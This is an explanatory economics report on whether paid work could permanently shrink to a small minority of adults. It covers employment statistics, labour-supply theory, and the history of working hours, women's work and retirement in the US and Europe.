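# Whether paid work can shrink to a small minority of people, and what the history of employment suggests

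## What counts as paid work, and how many people do it now

Paid work is work that people do for wages or profit. It includes the work of employees and of self-employed people, such as a plumber, shopkeeper or farmer with their own business. It excludes housework, care of one's own children and parents, and unpaid help in a relative's business, however long the hours. In most rich countries, more than half of all adults do some paid work in an ordinary week.

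Machines have taken over human tasks for two centuries without making paid work rare, but progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the question of whether they could. Paid work could shrink if people grow rich enough to want less of it, receive an income without it, lose their tasks to machines, or find that wages are too low to make a job worth having. New occupations, customers who want some things done by a person, and governments that protect jobs or push people into them all help sustain it.

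A "small minority" here means that fewer than about one adult in five does paid work, and that the change is permanent, which rules out a deep recession. The cutoff is arbitrary, and one in four or one in six would work almost as well. But one in five is far below the current share in any rich country and slightly below the lowest share in any country.

### How the rates fit together

Official statistics sort adults into the employed, the unemployed and those outside the labour force. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), the US government's monthly jobs release, counts people as employed if, in the survey week, they did any paid work, worked in their own business or on their own farm, or worked at least 15 unpaid hours in a family business. People with jobs who were on holiday, off sick or on strike still count as employed. The unemployed are people who had no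 job, were available for one and had actively looked in the previous four weeks, plus those on temporary layoff who expect to be recalled. The employed and the unemployed together make up the labour force. Everyone else is outside it, including most students and pensioners, people who keep house and people too ill to work.

Three rates follow. The participation rate is the labour force as a share of the adult population. The unemployment rate is the unemployed as a share of the labour force, not of the population. The employment rate, or employment-to-population ratio, is the employed as a share of the population, and it is the one that matters most here. One line of arithmetic connects them:

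employment rate = participation rate × (1 − unemployment rate)

With 62% of adults in the labour force and 4% of those unemployed, about 59.5% of adults have jobs (0.62 × 0.96). In October 2026, about 163.6 million Americans had jobs, out of 275.7 million people aged 16 and over outside the armed forces and institutions such as prisons. For employment to fall to 20% of that population, or about 55 million people, about 108 million would have to stop working, which is two of every three workers.

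Under this formula, paid work could shrink to a small minority of people in two very different ways. Unemployment could rise to 68% while participation stayed at 62%, which would be an unprecedented catastrophe. Or participation could fall to about 21% while unemployment stayed at 4%, and the monthly headlines would still report a healthy labour market. The unemployment rate is therefore a poor gauge of whether paid work is disappearing.

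The latest American figures are a small example of this. Unemployment fell to 4.0% in November 2026, but Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) also reported that the labour force shrank by 178,000 and that participation slipped from 61.9% to 61.8%. Elise Gould's *A weakening labor market* (2026), a commentary for the Economic Policy Institute think tank, pointed out that unemployment fell because workers left the labour force, while the employment rate did not move. That rate was 59.3% in October, and the formula gives the same figure for November.

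One month's change in employment means little on its own, because the survey of about 60,000 households is too small to detect a change of less than roughly 650,000 people, a quarter of one per cent of the adult population. Counts of people are also hard to compare across years. The economist Guy Berger explains in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (2026) that each January the Bureau adopts new population estimates without revising the earlier months, which leaves a break in the series. The published numbers show the labour force shrinking by a million people over the past year, but an experimental series that removes the break shows it growing by 337,000.

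Most people without a job are not looking for one. Of the 105 million American adults outside the labour force in October, 6.0 million told the Bureau of Labor Statistics that they wanted a job, and only 448,000 of those had given up looking because they believed there was none for them. If the 6.0 million and all 7.1 million unemployed people found work, the share of adults with a job would rise to about 64%. The other 36% are out of paid work for reasons such as age, study, illness and family.

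The better-known payroll figure, which fell by 6,000 in November, comes from a separate survey of employers. That survey counts jobs, so a person with two jobs appears twice, and it misses farm workers and most of the self-employed. The household survey is therefore the better source for how many people work.

### Who is in the denominator

Few 17-year-olds and few 80-year-olds have jobs, so the employment rate depends heavily on which ages it includes. Economists who want to leave out schooling and retirement look at prime-age adults, those aged 25 to 54. In the United States, 80.7% of them had a job in November, according to Berger. For that share to fall to one in five, about three of every four prime-age workers would have to stop doing paid work.

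Employment rates depend heavily on which ages are counted. The OECD, a club of 38 mostly rich countries, usually reports on people aged 15 to 64. For that group, the OECD (2026) gave an average employment rate of 72.1% and a participation rate of 76.7% in the first quarter of 2026, both at historic highs. The employment average gives Iceland the same weight as the United States. *Infra-Annual Labor Statistics* (2026), a series from FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, treats the OECD as a single area and put the rate at 70.3% in the third quarter of 2025. The companion FRED series, which also includes people over 64, put it at 58.0% in the same quarter, about 12 points lower.

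The gap is widest in Japan. According to the OECD's *Labour market situation* (2026), Japan's employment rate at ages 15 to 64 has exceeded 80% since the spring of 2025. The Netherlands has been above 80% since 2021, and Türkiye had the lowest rate in the OECD, at 55.1%. But because so many Japanese people are old, the rate for everyone aged 15 and over in Japan is about 62%, not far above the American rate.

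Ageing can lower the employment rate even if nobody changes their behaviour. Suppose that 75% of adults under 65 work and 10% of those over 65 do. If the older group grows from a fifth of all adults to three-tenths, the overall rate falls from 62% to 55.5%. Ageing cannot bring a country's rate close to 20%, but it can account for several percentage points of a long decline, so a forecast about "adults" has to be clear about whether it includes pensioners. The threshold of one in five refers to all adults, including pensioners, so it is easier to reach than the same threshold for people of prime working age.

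The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, estimates that 58.1% of people aged 15 and over worldwide had work in 2024, up from 55.8% in the pandemic year of 2020 (FRED, *Employment to Population Ratio for World*, 2025). So the shares for the United States, the OECD and the world all lie between 58% and 60%, measured on nearly the same population base. Rich countries have more pensioners and students than poor ones, but in many of them more women have jobs, and these differences roughly cancel out.

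Workers are already a minority of adults in Italy and Greece, though a large minority. Factshot's *Employment-to-population ratio*, a web table that copies the ILO estimates from the World Bank, lists the employed share for 2025 as 46.1% in Italy and 47.5% in Greece. In France it is 51.2%.

### What counts as work

Our World in Data's *Employment-to-population ratio* (2026) explains that the ILO's method counts people as employed if they worked at least one hour in the survey week. A student who tutors for an hour counts the same as a surgeon who works sixty. Work for wages and work for profit both count, and the standard behind these estimates also includes growing food for one's own family. Statisticians have since updated the definitions, and figures under the newer standard are not fully comparable with the older ones.

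The ILO divides workers by status into employees, employers, own-account workers (self-employed people with no regular staff) and contributing family workers, who help on a relative's farm or in a relative's shop without a wage of their own. It classes the last two groups together as "vulnerable employment" (Our World in Data, *Share in vulnerable employment*, 2026).

The choice of which of these groups to count as paid workers matters little in a rich country but a great deal in a poor one. In low-income countries, only 12.9% of working women and 25.6% of working men are employees, or roughly a fifth of all workers, according to *Opportunities in world of work* (2025), a blog post that reproduces ILO figures. Employment rates in such countries are among the highest anywhere, at 79.4% in Niger, 77.8% in Uganda and 77.5% in Burundi. With a fifth of workers being employees and just under 80%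 of adults working, perhaps 16 adults in 100 work for wages. If only wage work counted as paid work, a small minority would already be doing it across much of the poorest part of the world, because most people there farm or trade for themselves. A definition with that result is no use for asking whether work could disappear, so this report counts self-employment as paid work.

Contributing family workers are harder to classify because they work, often full days, without pay. Altiorem's *World of work series*, a summary of the ILO's 2026 report on employment trends, puts 14.4% of employed women and 6.1% of employed men in this group. Women hold about two-fifths of the world's jobs, according to the ILO's *Global job quality stagnates despite resilient growth* (2026), so family workers make up about 9.4% of everyone in employment. Leaving them out lowers the world's employment rate from 58%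 to about 53%. Older ILO estimates on IndexMundi's *World* page for contributing family workers show their share of employment falling from 19.6% in 1991 to 9.5% in 2019. When a farmer's daughter leaves unpaid work on the family farm for a factory job, the amount of paid work rises but the employment rate doesn't, because she was already counted as employed.

Because of the one-hour rule, the employment rate also doesn't measure how long people work. If 60 out of 100 adults each work 35 hours a week, which is close to the American average, they supply 2,100 hours in total. If machines cut the need for human labour to 700 hours, the community could keep 20 people on 35 hours and let 40 go, or keep all 60 on a little under 12 hours each. The official employment rate would fall to 20% in the first case and stay at 60% in the second, even though the total hours worked would be the same.

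A third quantity, the share of national income that goes to workers (the labour share), can also change independently of the other two. If new machines doubled output and every worker kept the same job at the same pay, a labour share of 60% would fall to 30%. People who predict that workers will lose out to machines may mean any of these three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

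### The countries where fewest people work

No country in the ILO estimates has an employment rate below 20%. The lowest of the 182 in Factshot's table for 2025 is São Tomé and Príncipe, at 21.2%, which is about half the rate of nearby Gabon and may well be an artefact. Next are Djibouti at 23.5%, Yemen and Somalia at 27.4% each, Syria at 31.9%, Afghanistan at 32.5%, Jordan at 33.4%, Eswatini at 33.7%, and Iraq and Nepal at 35.1% each.

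The exact order of these countries is not very reliable. Where a country has few surveys, the ILO fills the gaps with estimates from a statistical model, and Our World in Data repeats the ILO's warning against using these estimates to compare or rank countries. The conclusion that a group of countries has rates of about a third or lower is safer than the conclusion that Djibouti's rate is below Yemen's.

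Many of the countries on the list are in or near the Middle East, where custom keeps many women out of paid jobs. This can explain employment rates only down to roughly 35%. Of every 100 adults worldwide, 58 are in work, about 23 of them women and 35 men, so a country whose men worked at the world's average rate would still employ about 35% of its adults even if none of its women had counted work.

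If no women worked in Iraq and Jordan, their absence would explain almost all of the gap in employment between these countries and the rest of the world. Some women there do have jobs, so the men's rate must also be somewhat below average. In Yemen the absence of women can explain at most three-quarters of the gap, and in Djibouti at most two-thirds. Even if every worker in Djibouti were a man, fewer than half of the men would have jobs. Something else must also be lowering employment in Yemen and Djibouti, and a shortage of jobs for men is the obvious candidate.

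Employment surveys also miss some people who work. Our World in Data notes that they undercount women who do not regard what they do as employment, or whom others do not see as working. A woman who keeps goats and sells some of the milk may be recorded as a housewife in one country and as self-employed in another. Some women recorded as not employed therefore do paid work, and a great many of the rest do unpaid work at home.

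These countries offer a limited precedent for shrinking paid work to a small minority. A society can evidently function with two-thirds or more of its adults outside counted employment, but families in these countries live on one earner's income and depend on a great deal of unpaid labour. None of these countries reached such low employment by growing rich or automating work.

### Why people take a job or leave it

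Whether people would keep working in a much richer economy depends partly on what they want, which economists describe with three concepts. The *income effect* is the tendency to work less at a given wage as one gets richer, because one can afford more free time. The *substitution effect* is the tendency to work more when an hour of work pays more, because each hour off means losing more pay. A pay rise has both effects, so it can lead people to work either more or less. The *reservation wage* is the lowest wage at which a person would take a job, given their other income and what else they could do with the time.

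Suppose a woman has 80 hours a week to divide between work and free time, and she chooses the split that maximizes her spending money multiplied by her free hours. At $20 an hour with no other income, she works 40 hours, which gives her $800 to spend and 40 free hours. In general, with an hourly wage *w* and other weekly income *N*, she works 40 − *N*/(2*w*) hours, or not at all if that number is zero or less.

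| What happens | Hourly wage | Other weekly income | Hours she works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $20 | $0 | 40 |
| Pay rise, less a fixed charge of $400 | $30 | −$400 | 46.7 |
| Pay rise alone | $30 | $0 | 40 |
| Some income without work | $20 | $400 | 30 |
| A large income without work | $20 | $1,600 | 0 |
| Some income without work, and a collapse in wages | $5 | $400 | 0 |

The fixed charge separates the two effects of the pay rise. After the $400 charge, 40 hours of work would again leave her with $800, so she is effectively no richer, but an extra hour now earns her $30. She works 6.7 hours more, which is the substitution effect. When the $400 is returned, she uses the extra wealth to take more free time and works 6.7 hours less, which is the income effect. The two cancel exactly here only because of how she ranks her weeks. Someone who grew keener on leisure as they got richer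 would work less after a pay rise, while someone with expensive ambitions would work more. Theory does not establish which kind of person is typical.

Income that arrives without work is simpler because it has an income effect and no substitution effect. It also raises her reservation wage, which in this example is her other income divided by 80, so it is $5 an hour when she has $400 a week and $20 when she has $1,600. She can therefore end up out of work either because her other income raises her reservation wage above what employers offer, or because machines push the offer down to her reservation wage. The first would leave her better off and the second worse off, but both would look the same in a table of employment rates.

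Most employers do not let people pick their hours, and this changes the result. If the only job on offer is 40 hours a week at $20 an hour, the worker can no longer respond to extra income by working a little less. With $800 a week from other sources, she would like to work 20 hours. If she must choose between 40 hours and none, she is exactly indifferent, and with a dollar more she quits. The outside income at which she stops working has therefore fallen from $1,600 a week to $800. Rising wealth may thus lead to shorter weeks in an economy with flexible hours and to fewer workers in one with fixed hours.

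## Employment and working hours since 1870

Americans have grown many times richer since 1870, so their history is a test of whether wealth leads to shorter weeks or fewer workers. It mostly led to shorter weeks. The share of working-age people who work is about the same now as 150 years ago. Establishing this takes some care because, for the first 70 of those years, census takers left out most of the women who worked on family farms.

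### The missing farm women

Before 1940, the US census generally counted people as employed only if they reported a gainful occupation, meaning one that earned money. By the census definitions, the share of women aged 18 to 64 who had work rose from 16% in 1870 to 72% in 2019. These figures overstate the increase, because most working women in the nineteenth century worked on family farms without a wage. In 1890 about 4 million white married women lived on farms, but census takers recorded only about 23,000 of them as farm workers. In 1950, when far fewer people lived on farms, the figure was nearly 200,000.

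Ngai, Olivetti and Petrongolo (2024), in *Gendered Change*, rebuilt the series from individual census records. They count a woman with no gainful occupation as a farm worker if she lives on a farm and the head of her household is a self-employed farmer, and as a worker in the family business if the head runs a shop or workshop. They apply the same rule to men, mostly grown sons living with their parents, but it changes little because nearly all men reported an occupation. They drop the 1910 census, in which census takers were told to include farm wives and the resulting figure was out of line with the years around it.

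| United States, ages 18 to 64 | Start of series | 1940 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who work, including unpaid family workers (from 1870) | 56% | 45% | 74% |
| Men who work, including unpaid family workers (from 1870) | 96% | about 92% | 84% |
| Women's average weekly hours (from 1880) | 21 | 15 | 28 |
| Men's average weekly hours (from 1880) | 61 | about 40 | 35 |

Women's employment fell until 1940 and then rose, while men's declined throughout. Assuming equal numbers of men and women, the overall employment rate was 76% in 1870, just under 70% in 1940 and 79% in 2019.

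The rule for farm women is generous, since it counts each of them as a worker however little she did on the farm. Ngai and colleagues check it against time diaries that rural homemakers kept between the 1920s and the 1950s. In the 1920s, more than nine in ten of the farm women in these studies did some farm work, often with poultry or in the dairy, and they averaged about 15 hours a week in spring. Nearly all of them would count as employed by the current international standard. But since 1940 the American census has counted unpaid family workers as employed only if they work at least 15 hours a week, and only 20% to 40% of the farm women worked that much.

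The 15-hour threshold matters a good deal because unpaid workers make up about 40 of the 56 percentage points in the figure for 1870. If only 20% to 40% of them had met it, the rate for 1870 would be between 24% and 32%, and the early decline might disappear. But the diaries probably understate farm work. The women who kept them were unusually well educated, few wrote at harvest time, and hours spent cooking for hired hands were counted as housework.

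Hours are a safer measure than headcounts here, because a woman who spent eight hours a week tending hens adds eight hours rather than a whole worker. The averages in the table include people with no work, who count as zero. With the lowest plausible estimate of unpaid work, women's average still falls from 16.5 hours in 1880 to 13.2 in 1940 before rising. With the highest, it starts at 25 and reaches its low of 17 around 1960. Women's hours therefore still follow a U shape, though it may be shallow.

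The uncorrected census series is the better measure of paid work, since a farm wife without a wage did no paid work. In that series, about one American woman in six and nearly all men had paid work in 1870. The share for both sexes together rose from roughly 56% to 78% over the next century and a half, even as work was mechanized.

### Why women's work fell and then rose

Ngai and colleagues explain the U with a model of an economy with three sectors (farming, manufacturing and services), in which households also do their own cooking, cleaning and childcare. In the estimates they use for the years since 1950, output per hour rises by 3.6% a year in farming, 2.5% in manufacturing, 1.4% in services that people buy and 0.6% in housework.

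At first, farming is the largest employer. Families need a certain amount of food and do not want much more, so as each farmer grows more, the country needs fewer farmers. Cheap grain cannot replace schooling or a haircut, so labour moves into services, where output per hour grows slowly. Families buy some of these services and provide others at home, and as they get richer they also take more leisure. Men and women both work less for the market. Among women, all of the fall before 1940 comes from the decline of unpaid farm work.

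Later, with few farmers left, services drew workers mainly from factories. By then, families were also replacing more of their housework with close substitutes they could buy, such as restaurant meals and day nurseries, because productivity grew faster in these services than in housework. Economists call this *marketization*. Women had done most of the housework and also took many of the new service jobs, so their hours of paid work rose. Men depended more on factory work, and their hours kept falling. By 2019, 89% of working American women were in services.

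These shifts between sectors and out of the home account for almost all of the fall in hours that the model predicts before 1950. The prediction is about right for men and women combined, but it overstates the fall for women and understates it for men. The model also applies post-1950 productivity growth to the earlier period, although the scant evidence on farming before the 1950s suggests that productivity there grew by about 2.0% a year, not the 3.6% the model uses.

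After 1950 the same forces explain only about a quarter of the change in hours. They would have raised women's hours by 18% and cut men's by 3.4%, but women's hours actually rose by 80% and men's fell by 13%. Ngai and colleagues attribute much of the rest to growing demand for women within each sector, which may reflect machines that made strength less important, changing customs, or weaker discrimination. Ngai and colleagues infer the size of this shift from the same hours and wages that the model has to explain, so it is closer to a label for the unexplained part than to a measured cause.

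Working hours have fallen much less when housework is included. Women did about 40 hours of housework a week until the 1950s and about 25 in 2019, while men's housework rose from perhaps 3 hours a week in 1880 to 16 in 2019. Market work and housework together took up 61 hours a week for women and 64 for men in 1880, compared with 53 and 51 in 2019. The nineteenth-century housework figures are projections from later diaries, but if they are roughly right, total work fell by only about a sixth between 1880 and 2019.

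### Britain and the rest of Europe

In much of Europe, the official count of working women was already high around 1900. *Women Have Always Worked, Often in the Formal Labor Force* (a post on the blog Economist Writing Every Day) uses data collected by Olivetti to give participation rates for working-age women in the 1890s of 49.4% in Italy, 46.3% in France, 43.0% in Denmark and 38.2% in the United Kingdom, but 19.5% in the United States and 13.7% in Canada. Half of the 14 countries listed had rates above one-third.

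Some of this gap may come from differences in how countries counted workers. The United States and Canada had many family farms, where wives' work mostly went unrecorded, and other countries may have counted more family workers. Including unpaid work on family farms, the American rate in 1920 was 48% for white women and 68% for Black women, as high as any rate in the European list.

According to Erickson (2024), a historian of women's work, the 1851 census reported 43% of British women in "regular employment". The census did not define the term, so she treats the figure as a minimum. Women's participation reached 74% in 2018. According to UK Parliament's *Working miracles*, fewer than 10% of married women had jobs in 1931 and close to 40% in 1971, by which time employers short of workers had few other people to recruit. The share of men in paid work fell from 90% in 1921 to 69% more recently,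 partly because of longer schooling and retirement.

The U-shaped pattern in women's participation seems to be general. Olivetti (2014), in *The Female Labor Force and Long-Run Development*, found it in a sample of rich economies between 1890 and 2005, both across countries and within each one over time. The rising part of the U matters more for the future of paid work than the falling part, because women's entry into paid jobs offset the decline among men and can only happen once. In the United States, men's participation fell from 86.4% to 73.3% between 1950 and 2005, while women's rose from 33.9% to 59.3%, slightly below its 1999 peak of 60% (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Changes in men's and women's labor force participation rates*, 2007). The simple average of the two rates rose from about 60% to 66%. Since 2005 the overall rate has fallen to 61.8%, not far above its 1950 level.

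### Wage work is recent

Widespread wage employment is fairly recent. In *Patriarchy, Power, and Pay*, a study of American families since 1800, Ruggles (2015) estimates that only 13% of men aged 18 to 64 worked for wages in 1800. That share rose to a peak of 75% in 1970, then fell to 64% by 2013.

In 1800, three-quarters of the workforce farmed, and most of the rest lived off a family business, such as a tavern or a shoemaker's shop, where the whole household lived and helped. In 1850, about two-thirds of men were still farmers, proprietors, unpaid sons in a family business, or slaves. Another 15% were unskilled labourers, mostly farmhands who got much of their pay as room and board and seldom earned enough to marry. Women had even fewer openings, and the best were in factories, which employed 1.3% of women.

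Ruggles writes that wage jobs that could support a family were still scarce in 1850, and Ngai and colleagues call them rare before 1900. Factory jobs multiplied between those dates, but marriages in which the couple lived on the husband's wage while the wife stayed at home, which many people think of as traditional, were a majority in the United States only from 1920 to 1960.

Only a small minority of Americans worked for wages in 1800, as is still true in the poorest countries. The comparison with the present is loose, because most people who worked without wages then had a family farm or trade, while a worker who loses a job today usually has neither.

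### Where the hours went

The average man worked 61 hours a week in 1880 and 35 in 2019. Most of the drop came by 1940, and it came from shorter workweeks. Between 1880 and 1940, the average man's hours fell by 34%, while the share of men with work fell by only 4%. Outside farming, the typical workweek fell from 60 hours in the 1890s to 48 in the 1920s and 40 by 1940, as first the eight-hour day and then the five-day week became normal.

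Fusion Magazine's *America is Still Working* (2024), a report on the American Enterprise Institute's website, puts the employment rate for adult men and women combined at 56% in both 1915 and 1959. Hours per adult fell by 22% in those 44 years, all because workers put in less time. By contrast, the 7% fall in hours per adult between 2000 and 2019 came entirely from a drop in the share of adults who worked, from 70% to 65%.

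Other rich countries cut their hours too, often by more. In *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, Boppart and Krusell (2016) found that hours per person fell by about 0.46% a year across 25 countries between 1870 and 1998. They see no clear long-run trend in participation and attribute essentially all of the decline to shorter hours per worker. Longer schooling does not explain the decline, at least in the United States, where time spent on schooling rose by less than two hours a week per person between 1900 and 2005. Changes in the age structure also had little effect.

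### Keynes and the income effect

In 1930 the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a hundred years people would work about 15 hours a week. He had some reason to expect a large fall, since the average week in American manufacturing had shrunk from 61.8 hours in 1880 to 44.5 for men in 1930. But another century of decline at the same percentage rate would have brought it down only to about 23 hours, so his forecast required hours to fall faster than before. Instead, the American week has hardly changed in the past 50 years. Boppart and Krusell say Keynes was right that hours would fall but wildly wrong about how much.

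Their explanation is that the income effect of higher wages is slightly stronger than the substitution effect. Suppose a worker earns *w* an hour, works *h* hours and spends all her earnings, *c* = *wh*. She adds hours until the value to her of another hour's pay, *w* × *c*^(−σ), no longer exceeds the burden of working it. Here σ measures how quickly the value of extra spending falls as she spends more. If σ is 1, the wage cancels out and her hours stay the same, as with the woman in the earlier example who worked 40 hours at either $20 or $30. If σ is greater than 1, doubling her spending more than halves the value of the next dollar, so she works less when her wage rises.

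Boppart, Krusell and Olsson (2017), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, a set of slides on later work, put a number on the imbalance using data from many countries. In their estimate, hours vary with productivity roughly as

hours = constant × productivity^(−0.2)

When productivity grows by 2% a year, working hours fall by 0.4% and consumption rises by 1.6%, so people take about a fifth of the gain as free time and the rest as goods. Each doubling of productivity cuts working hours by 13%.

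This formula fits the American record well from 1915 to 1959 but badly over the following 60 years. Output per hour tripled in the first period, according to Fusion Magazine. The formula gives a 20% fall in hours, close to the actual 22%. In the second period output per hour nearly tripled again, which should have cut hours by another 19%, but hours per adult rose by about 5% because the entry of women into paid work outweighed everything else. Boppart and Krusell treat the postwar United States as an exception and point out that hours kept falling in most other countries.

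Fusion Magazine gives slower productivity growth as one reason the 15-hour week never came, but slower growth can explain only a small part of the gap. Productivity grew by 2.5% a year before 1959 and by 1.6% after 1969. The formula implies that hours in 2019 would have been about 8% lower if growth had stayed at 2.5% after 1969, and that productivity would have had to rise about 230-fold to cut the week from 44.5 hours in 1930 to 15. If the formula is even roughly right, Keynes's main mistake was about how much free time people would want.

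The same theory implies that fewer people will work if they cannot choose their hours freely, as in the earlier example of the 40-hour job. Krusell, Olsson and Boppart (2017), in *Labor Supply in the Future*, conclude that as productivity grows, "a smaller and smaller fraction of the population will be working". In their projections for the United States to 2060, women with young children stop working first. To reproduce the rise in women's employment since 1960, however, they had to assume that working was about 5.5 times as burdensome for women in the 1960s as in 2008. Their model therefore does not explain the largest change of the period, which makes it a weak guide to the next large change. Their prediction of fewer workers, unlike that of shorter hours, also has little support in the long-run data, since participation has shown no clear trend.

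### How far the trend can be extended

Men's hours fell by about 0.4% a year between 1880 and 2019. At that rate, they would take some 350 years to fall to a quarter of their present level. Today 79% of Americans aged 18 to 64 work. If total hours fell to a quarter and the working week stayed the same length, about 20% of them would have jobs.

For men and women together, the average fell from 41 hours a week to 31.5, or about 0.2% a year. At that rate, it would take more than 700 years to fall to a quarter of its level. For women alone, the average has trended upward since 1940, so it would never fall to a quarter if that trend continued.

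Projecting from a shorter period suggests a much larger fall in paid work. Ruggles extended the decline in men's wage work since 1970 in a straight line and projected that 44% of working-age men would have wage jobs by 2050. (A straight line through his figures for 1970 and 2013 gives about 55%.) He thought the era of wage labour might be beginning to end, but considered it equally possible that the decline was temporary.

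Explanations of past changes in working hours also lead to different predictions. In the model of Ngai and colleagues, richer people take more leisure mainly while food is still a large part of their needs, and this effect fades as they grow richer. Men's hours eventually start to rise, once manufacturing is small enough and the move from housework to bought services dominates for men as well. Boppart and Krusell assume an income effect that never fades, so hours keep falling. Both models are compatible with a large fall in men's hours since 1880, and more history of the same kind may not settle which is right for the next century.

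A new technology could change how fast hours fall even if people's wishes stayed the same. Under the formula, hours fall to a quarter when productivity has risen 1,024-fold, which takes 350 years at 2% growth a year. At 10% a year, it would take 73 years.

That calculation assumes that an hour of work earns more as productivity rises. *Labor supply when productivity keeps growing* (2023), a Norwegian School of Economics (NHH) summary of a later paper by Boppart, Krusell and Olsson, describes a future in which hours fall toward zero while hourly wages keep rising and workers keep a stable share of national income. People in that future work less because they can afford to. Machines that took over tasks without raising the value of the remaining human work could break the link between productivity and wages, a case left for later research in the 2017 slides. In the past, workers who left farms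 and factories found jobs in services partly because output per hour grew slowly there. A technology that raised productivity just as fast in offices, hospitals and kitchens would leave displaced workers no sector with slow productivity growth to move to.

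## How older men and children left paid work

Overall employment has no clear long-run trend, but two large groups left paid work. In 1880, 78% of American men aged 65 and over and about a third of boys aged 10 to 15 were in the labour force. By 1930 the shares had fallen to 58% and 6%, and by 2000 the share for older men was 17.5%. These are the closest precedents for paid work becoming rare. How far they apply to everyone else depends on whether these groups stopped working because employers no longer needed them or because they or their families could afford it.

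### A century of earlier retirement

Before the 1880s, American men generally worked as long as they could and had only about two years of retirement, often because of ill health, according to the Center for Retirement Research's *Will the Average Retirement Age Keep Rising?*. Costa's *The Evolution of Retirement* (1998) uses the censuses to trace how retirement changed after that.

| US men aged 65 and over in the labour force | Older definition | Current definition |
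|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 78.0% | |
| 1900 | 65.4% | |
| 1910 | 58.1% | |
| 1930 | 58.0% | |
| 1940 | 43.5% | 41.8% |
| 1960 | 40.8% | 30.5% |
| 1980 | 24.7% | 19.9% |
| 1990 | 18.4% | 16.3% |
| 2000 | | 17.5% |

The older definition includes any man who had an occupation in the previous year, so it gives higher figures than the current one. The figure for 2000 comes from Joanna Short's entry on retirement in EH.Net's online encyclopedia of economic history. Her table puts it at the end of the older series, so participation seems to fall through the 1990s, although it rose slightly under the current definition.

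Participation fell at every age, so longer lives explain little of the decline. Among 70-year-old American men, it fell from 81% in 1880 to 22% in 1990. In Britain, participation among men over 65 also fell, from 73.6% in 1881 to 31.1% in 1951.

### Health, farming and the factory

Poor health makes some men retire, and a third of the retirees in one American survey from 1941 and 1942 gave it as their reason. But it can't explain the trend, because older men became healthier. According to Short, chronic conditions were much more common among old people born in the nineteenth century than among men born in the twentieth.

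The decline of farming explains more. An old farmer could leave the heavy work to a son or a hired hand and keep working, which a factory worker could not do. Half of men over 65 lived on farms in 1880, but only 22% did in 1940. Over the same period, labour force participation fell from 87% to 62% among those on farms and from 66% to 37% among the rest. If half had still lived on farms in 1940, about 49.5% of older men would have been in the labour force, rather than about 42.5%. The move away from farms therefore accounts for about 7 points of a 34-point fall, or a fifth, which matches an estimate by Lee that Short cites. This estimate is probably too high, because farmers often moved to town when they retired, which lowered the participation rate there.

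Many people at the time blamed industry for pushing older men out of work. A factory manager told researchers in 1924 that the speed of production work set an age limit of 40 to 45, and a 1930 study found that 71 of 224 American factories had a maximum hiring age. Census records from 1900 and 1910 partly support this view. Older workers were no more likely than younger ones to become unemployed, but they stayed unemployed longer, and the older a man was when he lost his job, the more likely he was to retire. Employers' reluctance to hire older men cannot fully explain the decline, though, because participation also fell in the countryside. Costa adds that an older man who could not find a satisfactory job would retire only if he could afford to.

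### Government pensions

Social Security, the US federal pension system, began monthly payments in 1940. By then, 58% of the decline in paid work among older men between 1880 and 1990 had already happened, so Social Security cannot have started it. But governments had been paying old people in other ways.

Fetter and Lockwood (2018), in *Government Old-Age Support and Labor Supply*, studied Old Age Assistance, a programme for the elderly poor that the states ran with federal help from the mid-1930s. By 1940 it supported 22% of people aged 65 and over. Some states paid far more than others, and almost none paid anyone under 65. Fetter and Lockwood therefore compared men's labour force participation by age in generous and less generous states. It was almost the same in both groups up to 65, then fell further in the generous states. They estimate that the programme cut participation among men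 aged 65 to 74 by 8.5 percentage points, more than half of the fall during the 1930s.

Most states reduced the payment by a dollar for every dollar a man earned, so the programme made work less rewarding as well as less necessary. In Fetter and Lockwood's model, this rule accounts for 46% of the programme's effect on work. The rule did recipients little harm, because many would have retired anyway and most of the others had poor earnings prospects. A dollar of benefits was worth about as much to them as 95 cents of income without conditions. In the same model, Social Security accounts for at least half of the further decline in work between 1940 and 1960, even on cautious assumptions.

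The remaining third of the fall, 20 points, came before 1930, all of it between 1880 and 1910. In those years the US government also paid pensions to veterans of the Union Army, which fought for the North in the Civil War. About a fifth of white men aged 55 and over received one in 1900. But participation among older British men fell by 17 points between 1881 and 1911, even though Britain had no equivalent pensions and introduced its first state pensions only in 1909, for people aged 70 and over. Rising income is the most likely cause common to both countries.

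### What the Union Army pensions revealed

The Union Army pensions also offer a way to measure how income affects work, much like modern experiments that give people money, though they were not designed for that purpose. A veteran received his pension whether or not he worked, and it averaged about a third of a labourer's income. The effect of the money is hard to isolate because sicker men got larger pensions and also had more reason to stop working.

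Costa (1998), in *Income and Retirement*, got around this by using a quirk in the pension rules. A veteran who could trace his disability to the war received much more than an equally disabled man who could not. Among veterans in poor health in 1900, those who could averaged $20.10 a month and those who could not averaged $10.90. Proving the link depended on a man's service record and on the medical theories of the day, many of which were wrong. Costa matched pension files to census records for 526 veterans in 1900 and 923 in 1910, and compared men with similar health, age and occupation but different pensions.

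An extra $10 a month in pension raised a man's probability of being retired by 9 percentage points in 1900, when about 17% of the sample were retired, and by 11 points in 1910, when 40% were. By Costa's estimates, a 10% larger pension went with about 7% more retired men in 1900 and 5% more in 1910 (elasticities of 0.73 and 0.47).

Men who could attribute their disabilities to the war may still have been sicker in ways that the examining doctors missed. Confederate veterans provide a separate check, because they fought in the same war but received small pensions or none. In 1910 about 90% of Union veterans drew a pension, which averaged $172 a year. Fewer than 30% of Confederate veterans had one, and theirs averaged $47. Among northern-born men aged 62 to 79, Union veterans were about 12 percentage points more likely to be retired than comparable men who had not served. Among southern-born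 men, the gap between Confederate veterans and men who had not served was under one point and statistically indistinguishable from zero. If war injuries had caused the Union veterans to retire, Confederate veterans should also have been more likely to retire.

Using the 1910 elasticity, Costa calculates that rising income could explain 90% of the decline in older men's participation between 1900 and 1930. This is probably an overestimate, because most people grew richer through higher wages, and the calculation leaves out the substitution effect, by which higher wages encourage people to keep working.

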